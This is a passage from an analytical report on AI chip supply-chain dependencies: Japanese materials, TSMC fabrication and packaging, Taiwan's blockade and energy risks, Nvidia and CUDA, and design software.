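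The table covers six products that are especially important for AI chips. The shares are approximate, and most come from industry estimates with little explanation of how they were made. Chipmakers rarely publish how long they take to approve a supplier, so the last column gives rough ranges based on normal industry practice. These ranges apply to a new supplier that already has a working product and enough capacity.

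| Product | Leading Japanese firms | Japanese share | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist coaters and developers | Tokyo Electron, SCREEN | About 90%; almost all for EUV | 1 to 2 years |
| Advanced photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | About 90% | 6 months to 2 years |
| EUV mask blanks | Hoya, AGC | Nearly all | 1 to 2 years; longer for a newcomer |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | Close to 100% | Several years for an equal |
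| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | 50% to 60% | 6 to 12 months |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto | Over 95% | 1 to 3 years |

**Coaters and developers** spin liquid resist onto the wafer in a film a few tens of nanometres thick, bake it, and later wash away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, depending on the resist. Small differences in temperature or thickness alter the width of the printed lines, so a fab that changed supplier would have to readjust every lithography recipe that the old machines handled. Samsung's subsidiary Semes, in South Korea, makes competing machines but has little presence in EUV.

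**Photoresists.** The resist has to react to very little light and still leave smooth, narrow lines. Each maker keeps its formula secret, and each chipmaker tunes its process to a particular formula. In 2019, TSMC had to scrap wafers because of a bad batch of resist, which reduced its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million. Chipmakers are therefore reluctant to try new suppliers, even cheaper ones. Alternatives include South Korea's Dongjin Semichem, and the American company Lam Research has developed a dry resist that fabs deposit from a gas.

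A **mask blank** is the plate from which a mask shop makes a finished mask. For EUV, it is made of glass that barely expands when heated, covered with the same kind of reflective layers as the machine's mirrors. A bump a few nanometres high under those layers can cause a defect in every chip printed with the mask. Few companies can make blanks that are clean enough, so a buyer that lost access to both Hoya and AGC would have to wait for another company to learn how.

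**Mask inspection.** Lasertec, based in Yokohama, sells machines that check finished masks with EUV light, which shows defects as they will appear during lithography. Mask shops could instead inspect masks with DUV light or electron beams, for which the American company KLA sells machines, or print test wafers and check those for faults. These methods are slower or miss some defects. Losing Lasertec would not immediately stop production, because its existing machines would continue to work for some time.

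**Wafers.** Teece and Linden put Shin-Etsu and SUMCO's combined share at roughly 60%, and more recent estimates are somewhat lower. Wafers are the easiest of the six to buy elsewhere, because GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea all make advanced ones, and large chipmakers already use several suppliers. Capacity is the bigger problem, because those three companies could replace a lost shipment but would need new plants to replace half the world's supply, and building them takes two years or more.

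**Packaging film.** Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for the seasoning MSG, makes the insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in a processor's substrate. It developed the film in the 1990s from its work in chemistry. The film has to stick to copper, support very fine wiring and survive years of heating and cooling. Substrate makers design their products around it and their customers test the whole package, so both would have to run new tests if the film changed. Sekisui Chemical, which sells an alternative, is also Japanese.

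After Japan restricted exports of resist and other chemicals to South Korea in 2019, several Japanese suppliers invested in plants there. Such plants help buyers if Japan has an earthquake, but they help less if the parent company has to send ingredients or engineers from Japan. Staffing is also a problem in Japan. Teece and Linden report that the number of 25- to 40-year-olds working in the country's electronic components industry fell from 380,000 to 240,000 in ten years.

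### Which would be harder to replace

ASML would be harder to replace than any single Japanese supplier. Some other chemical companies already make usable resists. With enough money, another could probably do so within a few years, but no amount of money would create a second EUV machine maker in that time.

Losing Japanese materials would disrupt chip production sooner, however, than losing new machines from ASML. Fabs use up resist and wafers every day, and their stocks would last weeks or months. Resist and packaging film also have limited shelf lives, so buyers can't store several years' worth. If ASML stopped delivering machines, planned expansions would stall first, while fabs kept printing wafers with the machines they already had. Existing output would fall later, as those machines broke down and spare parts ran out. An interruption to ASML's servicing would therefore be more urgent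 than one to its deliveries.

A buyer could manage to replace one Japanese material, but doing without Japan altogether would be harder because the resist, the mask and the coating machine all affect the same printed line. If a fab changed several at once and its yield fell, its engineers would struggle to tell which change was responsible. Many of these products also have small markets, so a new supplier might never earn back its investment without a subsidy or a long-term contract. Japan's products may therefore be nearly as hard to replace as a group as ASML's machines, although few would be that hard to replace individually.

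Materials suppliers are also harder to track than ASML, which is well known in the industry and reports its capacity and sales every quarter. Teece and Linden cite the Japanese foreign-policy analyst Yoichi Funabashi, who says that before the chip shortages of early 2021 even Japan's government didn't understand its supply chains well enough and had no authority to investigate them. Governments that want to protect a supply chain could learn a lot by asking fabs which materials have only one approved supplier. Paying to approve a second supplier would cost very little compared with building a new fab.

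For EUV, customers have fewer practical options. They can stock spare parts, keep older machines in good condition and press ASML to spread its work over more sites. In September 2026, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven. It will add capacity, but it is only a few kilometres from the main campus in Veldhoven, so a regional power failure or flood could affect both. Other parts of ASML's supply chain are also vulnerable. In January 2022, a fire damaged part of an ASML plant in Berlin that makes components for EUV machines, although the company limited the effect on deliveries. San Diego, where ASML develops its light sources, is in an earthquake zone.

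Japan has much worse earthquakes. The one in March 2011 shut Shin-Etsu's wafer plant at Shirakawa and a plant in Utsunomiya owned by the American company MEMC. By one estimate at the time, the two plants made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. Shirakawa needed months to return to full production, and chipmakers got by on stocks and on wafers from other plants. Akimitsu cites studies of how losses from that earthquake and other natural disasters spread from suppliers to customers. Disasters do the most damage to customers when the lost input is specific and hard to replace. Wafers are less specific and easier to replace than most of Japan's specialities. If an earthquake stopped Ajinomoto's film production for as long as Shirakawa was down, substrate makers would have hardly any other suppliers.

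## Fabrication and packaging in Taiwan

TSMC makes the processors for nearly all the leading accelerators outside China, including those of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, even though Intel and Samsung have been making chips for longer and can buy the same lithography machines, resists and wafers. OpenAI also chose TSMC for Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

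Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6.4%. Zeng (2026), of the research company IDC, forecasts a TSMC share of 44% for 2026. This figure is lower because IDC also counts chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips vary. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan at 62% of world capacity for cutting-edge logic in 2024, while the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) says that about 90% of the advanced logic chips AI requires come from the island. The lower figure probably includes Intel and Samsung plants that few accelerator designers use, so the higher figure is the better estimate for AI.

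### Why defects matter so much for AI chips

A fab's yield is the share of its dies that work. The simplest formula for it is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. A die has A × D defects on average. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

A large accelerator die has an area of about 8 cm². A fab with 0.1 defects per cm² would get a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%, on that die, while a fab with 0.2 defects per cm² would get exp(−1.6), or 20%. For a phone processor of 1 cm², the same fabs would get 90% and 82%. The fab with more defects could therefore compete for phone chips, but it would get fewer than half as many working accelerators from each wafer.

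A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 cm², of which 29 work at the better fab and 13 at the other. If a processed wafer costs $20,000, a realistic round number, each working die costs about $690 at the better fab and $1,540 at the other. The other fab would have to sell its wafers for about $9,000 to match the better fab's cost per working die.

Actual yields are higher than the formula suggests because defects tend to cluster, which spares other dies, and because designers include spare circuits, which let Nvidia sell a GPU with a few faulty cores switched off. Designers can also raise yields by using smaller dies. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 4 cm² die yields 67%, and manufacturers can test the dies and discard the bad ones before joining the good ones in pairs. Foundries keep their real defect densities secret, so 0.1 and 0.2 are only illustrations.

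TSMC's main skill is finding the source of defects. A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over several months. A fault may come from a stray particle, a slightly uneven film or two machines that work well separately but badly together, and it may not show up until many steps later. Engineers learn by changing one setting, waiting for new wafers and trying again, so a company that buys ASML's machines doesn't get this knowledge with them.

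### How TSMC stays ahead

A foundry that processes more wafers finds more defects and can fix them sooner. Better yields then attract more customers, whose orders increase the number of wafers it processes and pay for developing the next manufacturing process.

TSMC's phone-chip customers also help it improve new processes. Apple's phone processors have usually been among the first products on a new TSMC process, and the biggest AI dies have followed a year or more later. At 0.2 defects per cm², a phone chip is already profitable, but an accelerator may not be. TSMC can therefore improve a process while making chips that mostly work, whereas most of the chips would fail at a rival with only accelerator customers.

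TSMC had sales of $122.5 billion in 2025, and Samsung's foundry business had $12.6 billion, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan. If developing a new process cost each company $10 billion, that would equal 8% of TSMC's annual sales and 79% of Samsung's foundry sales. Samsung can cover the difference with profits from its memory business, but it needs a reason to keep doing so.

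Customers also find it hard to leave TSMC. Engineers design a chip for one foundry's process, and moving it to another usually means redoing much of the design, which can take a year or longer. Nvidia can show TSMC its designs without worrying that TSMC will sell a competing chip, whereas Intel sells its own AI chips. TSMC also has its suppliers close by. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 chip companies in Taiwan, from design to testing, and considers this cluster difficult to copy elsewhere.

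TSMC could still lose its lead despite these advantages. Intel had many of them until the 2010s, when it fell behind after repeated delays to one process. Shortages also give TSMC's smaller customers a reason to look for other suppliers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

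Intel and Samsung both got a 2-nanometre product to market before TSMC did. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 to the first quarter of 2026 and forecasts TSMC's first 2-nanometre device for the third. But Panther Lake is a laptop processor and the Exynos is a phone processor, so their dies are small, and each company was making its chip for itself. These products don't show that either company could make large dies for Nvidia at a competitive cost.

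Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung's chances of winning advanced orders depend mainly on better yields from its 2-nanometre process. Samsung's foundry revenue is about a twelfth of TSMC's, so even doubling its output within a year would replace less than a tenth of what TSMC sells. Tesla, an important new customer, agreed in 2025 to use Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas. According to Mickle's February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, Elon Musk wanted the deal because he was worried about an attack on Taiwan.

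Intel is further behind as a foundry. It was outside the top ten by revenue in the third quarter of 2025. In *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*, Lapedus expected the business to keep losing money for the foreseeable future. But Mickle reports that the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the company, Nvidia invested $5 billion, and Apple's engineers held all-day meetings to evaluate Intel's manufacturing.

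Neither company is yet a second source for accelerators. Either could become one for some designs if customers placed orders now, even though TSMC is still cheaper and better, but few have wanted to. Mickle found that several chief executives didn't place significant new orders for American-made chips even after a classified briefing on Taiwan in July 2023.

### Packaging as a separate bottleneck

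TSMC can have enough processor dies and still be unable to ship accelerators, because the dies also need CoWoS packaging, which uses different machines and plants. In July 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

TSMC makes the interposers on separate wafers, then attaches the processor dies and memory stacks to them with many thousands of microscopic solder bumps. It fills the gaps with resin, cuts up the wafer and mounts each piece on a substrate. Silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so a large package can warp and break some of its connections.

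Interposers are also large. Only about a dozen measuring 6 by 6 centimetres fit on a wafer. Each generation of accelerators tends to need a larger interposer to hold more silicon and memory, so TSMC has to add packaging capacity just to ship the same number of accelerators.

A packaging mistake is expensive because it wastes parts that had already passed their tests. Suppose the dies and memory in one package cost $5,000. At a yield of 98%, the packager loses an average of $100 in parts for each package it starts, and at 90% it loses $500. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that TSMC's yield is above 98%. An outside packager would have to come close to that yield before a lower price could tempt Nvidia.

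Most capacity figures come from analysts and suppliers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, gives about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Zeng's figure, a TSMC target of 125,000, is close to the 2026 number. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027 and says that packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive. TSMC can therefore expand packaging faster than it can build a fab, but it couldn't replace a lost packaging plant within a few months.

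The main technical alternative is Intel's EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges in the substrate where two chips meet instead of a full interposer. Intel can package dies that other companies made, so a designer could in principle keep TSMC's processors and avoid its packaging queue. The designer would have to plan the package for EMIB from the start.

Chips made elsewhere go to Taiwan for the remaining production steps. The best-known examples are dies made in Arizona, which are flown to Taiwan for packaging. CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects most American-made wafers to depend on Taiwanese processes, suppliers and know-how even after packaging lines open in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 150 Taiwanese partners in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. AMD's competing Helios system also uses Taiwanese packagers and server makers.

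### What could stop production

A blockade would stop exports immediately, even if the fabs kept running. Taiwan would also lose deliveries of Japanese resist, spare parts for ASML's machines and fuel for its power stations. China might not call it a blockade. Bloomberg Economics suggests that China could announce customs inspections for all ships and aircraft and let only some through.

An invasion could permanently damage the fabs. The historic centre of Taiwan's chip industry is Hsinchu, on the coast facing China. Mickle notes that the government once discouraged manufacturing there because the nearby beaches are the best place for an amphibious landing. Missiles could hit the plants by accident, cyberattacks could cut their power and water, and engineers might refuse to come to work. If a war destroyed 100 EUV machines, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for a year and a half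 at its 2026 rate.

**Fuel.** Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. Gas provides 50.6% of its electricity, coal 31.2% and renewables about 15.4%, according to government figures from February 2026 in SETN's *封鎖啟示錄*. Gas is the biggest problem because it is hard to store. Taiwan requires 11 days of gas reserves, rising to 14 by 2027, compared with 90 days for oil, and its coal stocks last about a month or more, according to Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026). Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and by late November 2026 it had not decided whether to restart any.

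CSIS's *Lights Out?* reports on 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan. According to Taiwan News' summary, gas ran out within ten days in most of the games, and coal and oil ran out after 7 to 20 weeks without resupply. Electricity could fall to 20% of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). That roughly matches the fuel mix, since renewables alone would leave about 15%.

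Preparation makes a large difference in CSIS's scenario where nothing gets through a blockade. In CSIS's *Report Launch*, co-author Mark Cancian said that a Taiwan with bigger stocks and better plans would still have 80% of its electricity in week eight, while a Taiwan that had given up nuclear power and coal for gas and renewables would be down to 20%. CSIS doesn't conclude that a blockade would be easy for China, because it could escalate into a large war.

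China could also restrict Taiwan's gas supplies without a formal blockade. Fox News reports that in "Energy Siege", an exercise run by a Washington think tank and a Taiwanese research centre, a sustained campaign of administrative delays, cyberattacks and disinformation could cripple the grid within weeks.

War in the Middle East partly tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026 by closing the Strait of Hormuz and cutting off gas from Qatar, one of Taiwan's main suppliers. In June, Taiwan's state oil and gas company hoped to receive new Qatari cargoes from early September (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). In July, the government brought its winter fuel planning forward, though domestic supply was still stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). The cabinet also proposed a $19.8 billion supplementary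 budget, nearly 70% of it for energy (Eco-Business, *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*).

That month Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the economy ministry dismissed his concerns. The events of 2026 partly support the ministry. They suggest that Taiwan can cope with losing one supplier when ships from other countries can still reach its ports, but in a blockade those ships couldn't get through.

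Earthquakes are frequent in Taiwan, but TSMC has so far recovered from them quickly. Shaking breaks quartz parts, misaligns machines and ruins partly processed wafers. In 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in central Taiwan stopped the Hsinchu fabs for days, largely because they lost power. After the strong earthquake off Hualien in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours and put its losses at about NT$3 billion ($90 million). An earthquake in January 2025, much closer to its Tainan plants, cost it about NT$5.3 billion. TSMC's main sites lie between Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south, so a single earthquake is unlikely to wreck them all, but it could bring down the power grid they share.

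**Water.** Fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water after many steps. During the drought of 2021, Taiwan's worst in more than half a century, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland, and TSMC trucked in water and kept its fabs running. The fabs also recycle most of their water, so a drought is more likely to cause a political fight with farmers than to stop production suddenly.

Labour is a slower-moving problem. The Stimson Center points to Taiwan's falling birthrate and existing labour shortages. TSMC can recruit abroad and automate more, but it is sending experienced engineers to start up plants in other countries, which leaves fewer in Taiwan.

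### What an interruption would cost

In the most recent detailed estimate, from February 2026, Bloomberg Economics projected that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. It projected that a full blockade without a war would cost 5.3% of world GDP, or about $5.9 trillion using the same GDP figure.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | |
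| Assumed length | One year | One year |
| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other industries that use chips | −30% | −65% outside China |
| US-China trade | 50% tariffs | None |
| Tariffs between US allies and China | 25% | 50% |
| **Effect on GDP in the first year** | | |
| World | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| United States | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan | −12.5% | −40% |

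The most important assumption is that factories cut production in proportion to the chips they lose. Industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year, so cuts of 30% to 60% would cost between $1.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion. The rest of the blockade's cost comes from their suppliers, from tariffs and from financial markets. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

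Some of Bloomberg Economics' estimates look too low. Its 40% loss for Taiwan in a war is based on other modern conflicts, but its 12.5% loss in a blockade is hard to reconcile with CSIS's finding that manufacturing could stop within a few months. Bloomberg Economics thinks a blockade would be broken or lifted well before a year was up. Its estimates also leave out Chinese bans on mineral exports, and it says a collapse in AI investment could make American losses larger than it estimates.

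Older estimates differ mainly because they measure different things:

- Bloomberg Economics made an earlier estimate in January 2024. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* assumed a bigger fall in advanced electronics, of 85%, because a war would also cut off most South Korean production.
- McKinsey wrote a confidential report for the Semiconductor Industry Association in 2022, which Mickle obtained. It put the loss at 11% of economic output in the United States ($2.5 trillion) and 16% in China ($2.8 trillion) if Taiwan's chips were cut off.
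- A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF (2025), estimated that a major disruption would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%. A price estimate is most useful for a partial shortage, in which buyers can still find chips if they pay enough.
- Walters, in *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy*, an undated article, cites a study in which a disruption could affect up to $1.6 trillion, or about 8% of US GDP. That is the amount of business exposed, and only part of it would be lost.

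The two most detailed studies also disagree about how long chip stocks would last. McKinsey expected many large American technology companies to have enough chips for several months, while Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. If McKinsey is right, a blockade of a month or two would do much less damage than the annual figures suggest.

For AI, the damage would build up gradually. Existing data centres would keep running on the accelerators they already have, so people could still use AI models. But almost no new accelerators would arrive, and AI companies would have to divide a nearly fixed amount of compute between training new models and serving their users. Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months if the fabs survived but had stood idle.

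### Does the silicon shield protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison coined the phrase "silicon shield" in 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chips help keep it safe. The argument is that China might not attack, because it would lose chips its own economy needs, and that if it did attack, the United States might defend Taiwan because it needs the chips too.

China would lose proportionally more than the United States in both the Bloomberg Economics and McKinsey estimates. It also couldn't simply take over the industry. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, argue that an invader could pump oil from a captured field, but a captured TSMC would soon need machines, chemicals and software from countries that would refuse to supply them. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China would have more reason to invade. They attribute the deterrent effect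 to the whole supply network, which they call a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of overlapping shields.

This reasoning applies to a government that wants the fabs, but the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its chips. China's leaders have sought unification since long before TSMC existed, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to it. Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, including TSMC. The more of its own chips China makes, the less it would lose in a war. American export controls also reduce that loss, because China already isn't allowed to buy the accelerators they cover.

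Leaders also sometimes accept enormous economic losses. Until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Mickle reports, American chip executives doubted that Xi would damage China's economy to take Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics argues that war is probably not imminent, mostly because of the military risk. It says American intervention could defeat an invasion, and a failed invasion would be a catastrophe for the Communist Party. The shield probably adds to China's caution, but it is unlikely to determine on its own whether China invades.

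It may matter more through its effect on Washington. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in January 2026 that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse". But the American interest in chips is strongest before a war starts, because once fighting has stopped the fabs, sending the navy won't restore production quickly, and a longer war could destroy more of the plants. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that protecting TSMC's factories can't justify American military intervention. Goldstein compares TSMC's investment in the United States to a bribe meant to keep Washington committed.

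Many Taiwanese, by contrast, worry that plants abroad will make the island easier to abandon. The Stimson Center says that American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, although it thinks closer ties between the two industries could still strengthen the shield. According to Mickle, Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology at home first.

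So far, the plants abroad have weakened the shield only a little, because their accelerator dies still need Taiwanese packaging. That could change as factories elsewhere take on more of the work. In the Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would have put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, because the United States and Europe will make more advanced chips by then. Germany would be safer but would have less of an economic stake in Taiwan's defence.

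Taiwan can also deter an attack by military means, whatever happens to its share of the chip market. *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* (Fan, 2026) reports that at a forum in Taipei in June, former White House official David Feith called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future. He added that underspending on asymmetric defence would be worrying. Asymmetric defence relies on relatively cheap weapons, such as sea mines and mobile missiles, that greatly increase an invader's losses.

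## Chip design, software and cybersecurity in the United States and Israel

American companies design nearly all the accelerators that TSMC makes. They also sell the software for designing these chips and many of the machines that fabs use alongside ASML's. Israel has a smaller role in the industry. Engineers there design chips and develop measuring tools, mostly for American employers, and Israeli companies are prominent in cybersecurity.

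### Nvidia's share of the accelerator market

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so it charged about four times what its products cost to make. Few companies can charge that much above cost unless their customers find it hard to switch suppliers.

Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from about 60% to 90%, mainly because they measure different things. Akimitsu gives 86%, and the Chinese business site Huxiu gave about 90% in August 2026, both probably shares of revenue. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* measures computing power instead, and puts Nvidia at 65.5% of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and China's Huawei 3%. Those shares give an HHI of about 4,800, a little above that of high-bandwidth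 memory.

These figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as the number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second divided by the number for Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Real performance can differ from these specifications, and most of Epoch AI's own estimates have a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction.

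Prices explain much of the gap between estimates of Nvidia's share based on revenue and those based on computing power. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000, while Google pays its design partner $12,000 for a chip that does the same work. If Nvidia supplies 70% of the computing power and Google 30%, Nvidia receives about 85% of the money ($21,000 of every $24,600). Computing power is the better measure of how much AI depends on Nvidia, because revenue also reflects Nvidia's higher prices.

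Google is the strongest rival. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 it owned more AI compute than any other company, thanks to TPUs, the chips it designs for itself. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Google used to keep TPUs in its own data centres. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that in October OpenAI said it planned to buy them, Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, and a filing from Anthropic, another AI developer, showed about $400 billion of commitments tied to them.

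The other challengers are much smaller. Amazon's Trainium chips brought in "multiple billions" of dollars in 2025, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia's AI Chip Supremacy*. AMD's data-centre business, which also sells ordinary server processors, had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 7% of Nvidia's total revenue in the closest matching quarter. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, doubts that AMD is taking any share of AI systems from Nvidia. Huxiu cites a count of about 150 companies working on more than 200 other AI chips, but few of these companies have sold many chips.

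Nvidia also books its suppliers' capacity well in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). TSMC and the memory makers may therefore have little capacity left to sell to a competitor, even one with a good chip. Google and Amazon still buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The biggest cloud companies, several of which design their own accelerators, provided 56% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

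### How CUDA ties programs to Nvidia

Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007. A GPU does thousands of small calculations at once, so a programmer has to specify how to divide the work, where to put the data and when one part must wait for another. CUDA lets programmers write these instructions in an extended version of C++, then translates them into machine code for Nvidia's chips. It also includes ready-made routines for the operations AI models repeat most, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia tunes these routines for each new chip.

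Nvidia gives CUDA away and makes its money on hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Nvidia's 2024 revenue from software and cloud services at about $2 billion, compared with about $100 billion from computing hardware.

Most AI developers never write CUDA code. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created, which calls Nvidia's libraries for them. PyTorch also works with AMD's equivalent of CUDA, so moving a common model to AMD's chips may take only days. Programs with custom routines, which AI companies write to run faster on a particular chip, are harder to move. Engineers have to rewrite those routines, adjust them to a different memory layout, and check that the results match, then track down faults that appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks. For a large AI company, the whole job probably takes several months to two years.

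Whether it is worth doing depends mostly on the size of the buyer. If moving costs a fixed amount F, and another chip does the same work for a fraction d less, a buyer that would have spent S on Nvidia's chips gains

d × S − F

Suppose the other chip is 20% cheaper than Nvidia's and moving a company's code to it costs $100 million. A company spending $10 billion on chips would gain $1.9 billion after paying for the move. A company spending $50 million would save only $10 million on chips, so it would stay with Nvidia unless its code was simple enough to move for less than that. AI models that write code should lower the cost of moving for everyone, which would make smaller buyers in particular less dependent on CUDA.

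Academic researchers, who usually have small budgets, have mostly stayed with Nvidia. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers cite each chip. Nvidia's A100 had 15,327 citations and the H100 and H200 together had 9,823, while Groq, the most-cited chip from a start-up, had 264. Students therefore keep learning on Nvidia's hardware and take that experience to their employers.

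Running trained models, known as inference, should be easier to move away from Nvidia than training them, because the program is simpler and a fault does less damage. But in June, Chen (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was extending further into inference.

American export rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, which has pushed buyers there toward domestic suppliers. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Nvidia's share of Chinese accelerator shipments at 34% in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose 86%, to 572,000. Analysts expect Chinese chips eventually to supply 90% of the country's market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply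 90% of the country's domestic market*. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had trouble training a model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's for training.

If Nvidia stopped selling chips, its rivals, whose combined share was 34.5% in late 2025, would have to produce nearly three times as much to fill the gap. They could not do that in a few months. But TSMC could switch much of the capacity that now makes Nvidia's processors to chips that Google, AMD and Amazon have already designed, and recovery might take a year or two. Losing TSMC would be much worse, because it would stop production for both Nvidia and its rivals.

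### Design software

Akimitsu's 74% share for the three leading EDA companies comes from the research firm TrendForce, which gives Synopsys 31%, Cadence 30% and Siemens EDA 13%. Synopsys reported revenue of $7.05 billion for its 2025 fiscal year, including several months of sales from Ansys, its newly acquired maker of engineering simulation software. Cadence's 2025 revenue was about $5.3 billion. Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, is German-owned but still has its headquarters in Oregon. Washington restricted EDA sales to China for several weeks in 2025, and the rules covered Siemens as well as its two American competitors.

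The three companies' products overlap, but each company has its strengths. Synopsys leads in synthesis, the step that turns a written description of a chip into a circuit. Cadence is especially strong in analog design, where engineers still place many components by hand. Nearly every advanced chip goes through Siemens' Calibre, which checks the final layout against the foundry's rules. Most design companies therefore use software from at least two of the three.

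A chip designer that wanted to drop one software supplier would normally do so at the start of a new project. Its engineers would have to learn the new tools, rewrite the thousands of scripts that connect one design step to the next, and make sure that TSMC had certified the new software for the process they planned to use. A large design team might need one or two years, and would probably run both sets of tools during that time, since a mistake in an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars in new masks and delay the product by months.

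No one could design a leading-edge accelerator without software from at least one of the big three design-tool companies. Smaller companies sell tools for particular steps, and China's Empyrean covers a growing number of them. Engineers have used free software such as OpenROAD to design working chips, but on much older processes. Foundries work with the big three before a new process is ready, so a newcomer would also have to persuade TSMC to share its most valuable secrets.

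The damage from losing EDA would take time to appear. TSMC could keep making existing chips because it already has the masks. But the next generation would be late, and engineers could no longer correct errors in the current one. A company that tries to release a new accelerator every year, as Nvidia does, would start to suffer within months.

### Etching, deposition and inspection tools

Five companies sell about 70% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to Akimitsu. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, and the other two are ASML and Tokyo Electron. In their 2025 fiscal years, Applied had revenue of $28.4 billion, Lam $18.4 billion and KLA $12.2 billion. All three American companies are based in Silicon Valley but also build machines in Asia, particularly Singapore and Malaysia.

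In one common method of deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal so that they settle on the wafer below. In another, gases react on the wafer's surface and leave a film. Etching machines remove material, usually with a plasma that cuts almost straight down. For HBM, they drill thousands of deep, narrow holes through each memory chip, and the manufacturer fills the holes with copper to connect the stacked chips. KLA's machines scan wafers for defects and measure whether each layer has the right thickness and position.

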